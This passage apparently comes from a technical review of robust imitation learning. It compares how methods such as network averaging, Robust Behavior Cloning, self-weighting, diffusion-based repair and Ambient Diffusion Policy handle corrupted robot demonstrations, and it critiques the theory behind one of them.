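If memorization causes the failure, stopping training before the network fits the wrong records should help. Mallinar and colleagues saw this in their regression experiment, and Chen and colleagues report a similar pattern in control. On their lifting and walking tasks, plain cloning's performance dropped during training, which they attribute to the noisy records. A shifted average alone would not cause such a drop, but the unstable returns that Block and colleagues found on clean data might, so the curves suggest memorization but don't prove it.

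Held-out records can help choose when to stop training, even if they are corrupted too. A network can't predict the random errors in records it hasn't seen, so its held-out error tends to rise once it starts fitting the random errors in its training data. This check can't detect corruption that shifts the average action, because the held-out records contain the same shift.

Averaging the outputs of several networks is another way to reduce errors that differ between networks. Chen and colleagues trained five networks on the same noisy file, changing only the order of the records. The table compares the average of the five with a single network trained on data that their method had repaired.

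| Task | One network, noisy data | Average of five, noisy data | One network, repaired data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an object | 44.4% | 51.4% | 90.5% |
| Push an object | 68.0% | 72.3% | 79.6% |
| Turn a block in the hand | 45.6% | 51.0% | 51.7% |
| Walk (return) | 4,457 | 5,171 | 5,066 |

On the hand and walking tasks, averaging five networks helped about as much as repairing the data. Some of that gain is unrelated to corruption, since averaging also raised the walker's return on repaired data, from 5,066 to 6,168. On the lifting task, averaging recovered only 7 of the 46 points lost. Averaging can't cancel errors that all five networks share, and they may have all learned the same weakened response to noisy states or memorized the same wrong records.

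Training each network on a separate fifth of the file should cancel the effect of memorized records, because only one of the five networks trains on any given record. When Chen and colleagues tried this, lifting success fell to 30.6 percent. Each network had only about 2,000 pairs, so the shortage of data probably outweighed any benefit.

### Robust Behavior Cloning

Liu and colleagues designed their algorithm, Robust Behavior Cloning, to withstand the adversary in their definition of corrupted data. It builds on an old estimator called the median of means, which splits a sample into batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages. A few wild values can ruin some batches without moving the median far. The algorithm applies this idea to the training loss:

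1. Start with two randomly initialized policies, π and π′.
2. Split the whole file at random into batches of b records.
3. For each batch, compute the average loss of π minus the average loss of π′.
4. Find the batch with the median difference.
5. Update both policies on that batch, then make a new random split and repeat.

These steps approximate the solution of

min over π, max over π′, of median_j [ℓ_j(π) - ℓ_j(π′)]

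where ℓ_j is the average loss on batch j. The maximum picks out the rival policy that improves on π the most on the median batch. A good π leaves even the best rival little to gain.

Step 5 updates π by gradient descent and π′ by gradient ascent. The loss of π′ has a minus sign in the objective, so ascent lowers it. Both updates are therefore ordinary cloning steps, and all the robustness comes from the choice of batch.

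A single state with one torque shows why this choice helps. Let b = 1, and let the two policies output μ and μ′. The difference in squared error on a record a is

(a - μ)² - (a - μ′)² = (μ′ - μ)(2a - μ - μ′)

This difference rises or falls steadily with the torque a, so the record with the median difference is also the one with the median torque. The update pulls both policies toward that record, which gives the same solution as absolute error. With larger batches, the solution is the median of the batch averages, which can be quite different from the median torque. The next table shows the larger-batch solution for a torque of 0.6 and ε = 0.2.

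| Batch size b | Share of batches with no wrong record | Wrong values are a random ±1 | Wrong values are all -1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.48 | 0.48 - 0.20 = 0.28 |

With a batch size of b = 5, two thirds of the batches contain a wrong record, but the median is still right when the errors have random signs, because they push some batches up and others down. At b = 10, the method does no better than plain averaging. Batch size therefore matters a great deal, but Liu and colleagues don't state the one they used.

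The method's return stayed close to that of cloning from clean data on all four robots, with both kinds of replacement, up to the highest ε tested, 0.20. At ε = 0.15, it also nearly matched cloning from clean data across file sizes from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs. The method takes extra computing time because step 3 evaluates every record in the file before each update. The table gives the time to first reach 95 percent of the expert's return.

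| Robot | Cloning, clean data | Robust Behavior Cloning, corrupted data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 88 s | 368 s | 4.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 174 s | 597 s | 3.4 |
| Walker2D | 159 s | 385 s | 2.4 |
| Ant | 49 s | 134 s | 2.7 |

Liu and colleagues call these times comparable. That description fits the hopper less well, though six minutes is still manageable. They reached these speeds by updating on several batches around the median instead of one. This makes the method resemble a trimmed loss, which excludes the records with the most extreme losses from each update.

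Trimming can discard a correct record from a rare state, such as the hopper catching itself, because the record looks extreme. Liu and colleagues raise this objection against methods that weight records by their likelihood, but it could also apply to their own method. The formula above gives extreme differences in states where the two policies disagree, and they are most likely to disagree in rare states. The good returns suggest that this did little harm on these four robots.

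### Does the theory explain the result?

The theory requires the batch size b to be at most 1/(3ε). This gives at least 3εN batches, and εN corrupted records can spoil at most εN of them, so at least two thirds are clean. At ε = 0.1, the condition allows batches of three. At ε = 0.2, it allows only b = 1, which means choosing single records. Above ε = 1/3, no whole number satisfies it, although the theorem is stated for every ε below 0.5. A weaker condition, b below 1/(2ε), would still leave a majority of batches clean and would allow b = 1 over the whole range.

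The main theorem bounds the squared total variation distance between the learned policy and the expert, averaged over the expert's states. This distance is 0 when two policies choose actions with identical probabilities and 1 when they never overlap. With probability at least 1 - c₁δ, where c₁ is a constant, the bound is of the order

log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ

Here |Π| is again the number of candidate policies, and τ is the final value of the training objective. The first term matches the rate for clean data, as Liu and colleagues emphasize. But they also write that τ contains a part of order 1/b, which they equate with ε, and this part doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. At ε = 0.2, b must be 1, so 1/b is 1, the largest value the squared distance can have. Constant factors aside, a policy that has nothing in common with the expert would then satisfy the bound.

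The theorem bounds the lost return by the square root of the same sum times 1/(1-γ)². If the discount factor γ is 0.99, that multiplier is 10,000, while the largest possible return is 100 for rewards of at most 1. If τ is 0.1, the bound is over 3,000. It falls below 100 only if τ is less than 0.0001, or about one wrong record in 10,000 if τ is as small as ε.

The published proof also has gaps. It derives one inequality for clean batches and another for the median batch, then applies both to the median batch without showing that it is clean. An adversary could well make a corrupted batch the median one. This gap looks repairable if the proof instead uses a clean batch whose difference is no larger than the median. At least a sixth of the batches qualify, because at least half have a difference that small and at least two thirds are clean.

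Another step looks harder to fix. The proof multiplies the evidence from one batch by N/b, as though b records were as informative as all N. It then moves this factor outside the logarithm of an expectation, which in general changes the value. For any positive random quantity Y and any c above 1, the average of Y^c is at least the c-th power of the average of Y, which is the opposite of the inequality the proof needs. Without the multiplication, the same steps give a statistical error of order log(|Π|/δ)/b, which more data would not reduce. A proof that combined the evidence from all the clean batches might restore the claimed rate, but this one does not appear to establish it.

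The experiments therefore have to be judged on their own. They show that a rule for choosing batches can recover the expert's performance from randomly corrupted files, but not that it would work against the adversary in the definition, who could make all the errors point the same way. The table of batch sizes suggests that such errors could defeat the rule at a batch size that handles errors with random signs perfectly.

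### Weighting records by an earlier policy

Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, took a different approach, which keeps every record but gives unlikely ones less weight. They first train a policy by plain cloning. Then they train a new one from scratch, multiplying the log-likelihood of each record by the probability density that the old policy gives the recorded action:

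L(π) = -(1/N) Σ π_old(a_i | s_i) · log π(a_i | s_i)

The new policy then supplies the weights for the next round. The experiments ran for five rounds. Each round trained five networks on separate parts of the file and averaged their probabilities.

In the running example, this works within three rounds. The correct torque is 0.6, and a fifth of the records have a random ±1 instead. Plain cloning with a Gaussian policy learns a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.51. When this policy sets the weights for the second round, a record of -1 gets about 1.5 percent of the weight of a correct record, but a record of +1 gets 61 percent. The second-round mean is therefore slightly too high, at 0.626, but the standard deviation shrinks to 0.12. In the third round, the records at +1 also lose nearly all their weight, and the mean settles at 0.600.

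Sasaki and Yamashina tested demonstrators that erred at each step with probability ε, up to 0.5. The wrong actions were drawn at random from a fixed range, scattered around the expert's action, or always zero. Constant zeros were the hardest to handle. A narrow cluster of wrong actions can have a higher peak density than the expert's varied actions, and the weighting then favors the wrong actions.

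One comparison, with random wrong actions and 50,000 pairs, varied the number of networks separately for the final policy and for the weights. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1, and they are averaged over four robots and three runs. The value of ε isn't reported.

| Training | Networks in the final policy | Networks that set the weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
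| Plain cloning | 1 | None | 0.20 |
| Plain cloning | 5 | None | 0.44 |
| Weighted | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Weighted | 1 | 5 | 0.65 |
| Weighted | 5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Weighted | 5 | 5 | 0.75 |

The averages combine very different results across robots. The full method matched the expert on Ant and HalfCheetah but reached only 0.57 on Hopper and 0.36 on Walker2D. It did better in another test with more data, where the noisy demonstrations came in sets of 10,000 pairs, with ε rising from 0.05 to 1 in steps of 0.05. There it matched the expert on all three robots tested, including Hopper. If every set counted equally, 52.5 percent of those actions were wrong. The method can evidently succeed even when more than half of the actions are wrong, provided the wrong actions are scattered, since the expert's action may still be the most common one.

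At ε = 0.3, increasing the dataset from 5,000 to 100,000 pairs barely improved the average of five plainly cloned networks, while the weighted method rose to the expert's level. Averaging reduces errors that differ between networks, and more data reduces sampling error, so neither kind of error seems to be what limited plain cloning. A shift in the average action the networks learn fits the result better. Random actions centred on zero would shrink the learned torques to about 70 percent of the right size, however large the dataset, and the weights remove that bias. Memorization may still have contributed, because averaging five networks can't remove its effects completely.

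### How early mistakes can reinforce themselves

Self-weighting takes its weights from a policy trained on the same bad data. If that policy has memorized a wrong record, it gives the wrong action a high density, the record keeps a high weight, and the next policy learns it too. Liu and colleagues offer this as the reason self-weighting did worse than their own method in their tests.

Separate training sets offer some protection against memorization. A network that memorizes a record raises only its own density at that record, and the four networks that never saw it lower the average. This may explain why a single weighted policy scored 0.65 when five networks set the weights but 0.37 when one did.

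Chen and colleagues retested the method on their four tasks and found almost no advantage over averaging five plain networks. On the lifting task, for example, the method succeeded in 52.9 percent of trials, compared with 51.4 percent for the plain average, and its results varied about twice as much between seeds. They blame noisy records for distorting the weights early in training. But they trained all five networks on the whole file, which removes the protection just described. Their noise also averaged zero, so there was little shift for the weights to correct apart from the effect of noisy states.

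Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020) ran into the same problem with a different kind of method in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*. They trained a classifier to tell expert records from the rest, then used its output as the reward for reinforcement learning, which took 20 million simulator steps. The classifier needs examples of bad records. If it labels some itself, training on its own mistakes makes it more confident in them. To avoid this, they split the data in two and trained a classifier on each half, with each one labelling bad records for the other.

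Exchanging labels between classifiers worked better than letting one classifier label its own data. Tangkaratt and colleagues also used a loss chosen to resist wrong labels, in which the penalties for calling a record good and for calling it bad always add up to the same constant. That loss was less robust without the exchange of labels, so here too a better loss was not enough by itself, although it was used to train a classifier rather than a cloned policy.

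### Repairing the demonstrations

Chen and colleagues try to correct the wrong values instead of ignoring them. A filter first compresses each state and each action with a small neural network, then checks how isolated the result is from its nearest neighbors. It marks the less isolated half of the states and the less isolated half of the actions as clean, and flags the rest. Two diffusion models, trained on pairs in which both parts passed the filter, then make the repairs. One corrects a flagged action from its state, and the other corrects a flagged state from its action. If both are flagged, the method drops the pair. Another network estimates how noisy each value is, so that the repair changes slightly noisy values little or not at all.

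The method needs no labels, but it assumes that most of the data is clean and that errors in states and actions are independent. The table shows its success on the lifting task under different noise distributions.

| Noise added to a corrupted value | Plain cloning | Cloning after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, average zero | 44.4% | 90.5% |
| Laplacian, average zero | 54.0% | 87.4% |
| Uniform, average zero | 74.8% | 72.0% |
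| Gaussian around either -0.4 or +0.4 | 45.4% | 89.2% |
| Half Gaussian, half uniform | 17.8% | 82.2% |
| Gaussian, shifted by +0.4 | 8.8% | 76.4% |
| Uniform, shifted by +0.4 | 0.0% | 35.8% |

The method failed on uniform noise because this noise spreads wrong values evenly, so no value looks isolated. The large gains on shifted noise support the idea that a consistent offset caused the original policies to fail. They don't show whether the offset in the actions or in the states mattered more, because the repair corrects both.

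Success depended heavily on the share of data the filter kept. Noise affected 20 percent of the states and 20 percent of the actions, so a perfect filter would keep 80 percent of each. But keeping 80 percent gave 70.6 percent success, while keeping half gave 90.5 percent, so many noisy values must have passed the looser filter. Keeping 40 percent cut success to 32.6 percent, and keeping 30 percent cut it to 3.0 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute this collapse to lost coverage. The stricter filters may have removed the few records of the grasp.

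It is less clear how much the repair adds to the filter. A model that predicts an action from a state is itself a cloned policy, trained here on the filtered data. On the lifting task, a version that ignored the noisy value and generated a new one did almost as well as the full repair (89.9 against 90.5 percent). Chen and colleagues don't report the natural comparison, which is plain cloning on only the filtered pairs. A bad repair can evidently do more harm than the original noise, since generating new values on the walker lowered the return from 4,457 with the unrepaired data to 3,453.

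### Using flawed data for part of the training

The methods so far try to remove or correct bad records. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts what a policy can learn from them. A diffusion policy trains on demonstrations with different amounts of added noise. At high noise levels, only the broad shape of a movement remains visible, so the network learns the overall plan. At low levels, it learns fine details such as smoothness and grip. This approach suits robot movements because most of their variation is slow, and added noise hides the fast, small-scale part first.

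The user supplies a small set of trusted demonstrations and a larger set of flawed ones. The trusted set is used in training at every noise level. If the flawed demonstrations have good plans but poor details, they are used only above a threshold noise level. One can choose this threshold by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart and finding the lowest noise level at which it no longer can. If the flawed demonstrations have good details but wrong plans, they are used only at low noise levels.

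Wei and colleagues compared this with training on the trusted set alone and with co-training, which weights the two sets and uses both at every noise level. In the maze and arm-planning tests, the flawed demonstrations were jerky paths from a planning program that needs little compute. In the sorting test, the flawed demonstrations put the blocks in the wrong bins.

| Test | Trusted set only | Co-training | Ambient Diffusion Policy |
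|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 50 trusted and 5,000 jerky paths | 57.5% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Planning for a robot arm, jerky paths | 46.0% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| Sorting blocks, 50 correct and 200 reversed | 61.0% | 22.7% | 93.3% |

In the maze, co-training reached the goal as often as the new method, but its motion was jerkier, with about twice the average squared acceleration (62.2 against 31.0). The jerkiness therefore came from using the flawed paths at low noise levels. In the sorting test, co-training placed 87 percent of the blocks in a bin, but only 26 percent of those were in the right one. The new method placed 95 percent in a bin, and 98 percent of those were in the right one, so it learned to grasp from the reversed demonstrations without learning their bin assignments.

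The method also worked on real robots when the flawed set was a large public collection of mixed recordings. Over 20 trials per policy, robots trained with the method built block towers up to 33 percent taller than those from co-training and 84 percent taller than those from trusted data alone.

On the hopper, deleting the incorrect pairs would presumably have been enough. In the sorting test, deleting the flawed demonstrations left a policy that succeeded only 61 percent of the time, so the failure came from having too little good data as well as from the harm done by the flawed data. The method could work with 80 to 99 percent flawed demonstrations only because someone had identified a trusted set. The method doesn't yet handle differences in what the robot observes, so it wouldn't correct a miscalibrated joint.

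### What the successes cannot separate

The table shows which kinds of damage each remedy should be able to undo, based on how the remedy works and on the tests above.

| Remedy | Shifted average | Memorized records | Noisy states | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | Yes | No | Partly | A clean majority in each state |
| Averaging networks | No | Partly | No | More computing |
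| Robust Behavior Cloning | Yes, with small batches | Probably | Not tested | A rough idea of ε |
| Weighting by an earlier policy | Yes | Partly, if the networks train on separate data | Not tested separately | The right action as the main peak |
| Diffusion repair | Yes | Yes, if the filter works | Yes | Mostly clean data with independent errors |
| Ambient Diffusion Policy | Partly | Partly | No | A trusted set of demonstrations |

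Robust Behavior Cloning succeeded on the same corrupted files on which plain cloning failed. Its success doesn't show whether plain cloning failed because of a shifted average or because the network memorized wrong records, since the method should correct the average and also prevent most of the memorization. Discriminator weighting has the same limitation when it works as intended, since it also removes bad data from training.

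Training with absolute error would be more informative because it corrects the shifted average but still lets the network memorize. Trying this with the original hopper network and corrupted files would require changing one line of code. If the return recovered fully, the shifted average would be the likely cause. If it stayed low, memorization would be more likely, and stopping early or using a smaller network should help.

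These remedies all improve the policy's actions without changing how the robot responds to a wrong one, so their success doesn't show how much the control loop amplifies errors. Querying the expert in states the learner reaches comes closer to addressing the loop because it provides the correct response after a deviation, but it also adds new data.
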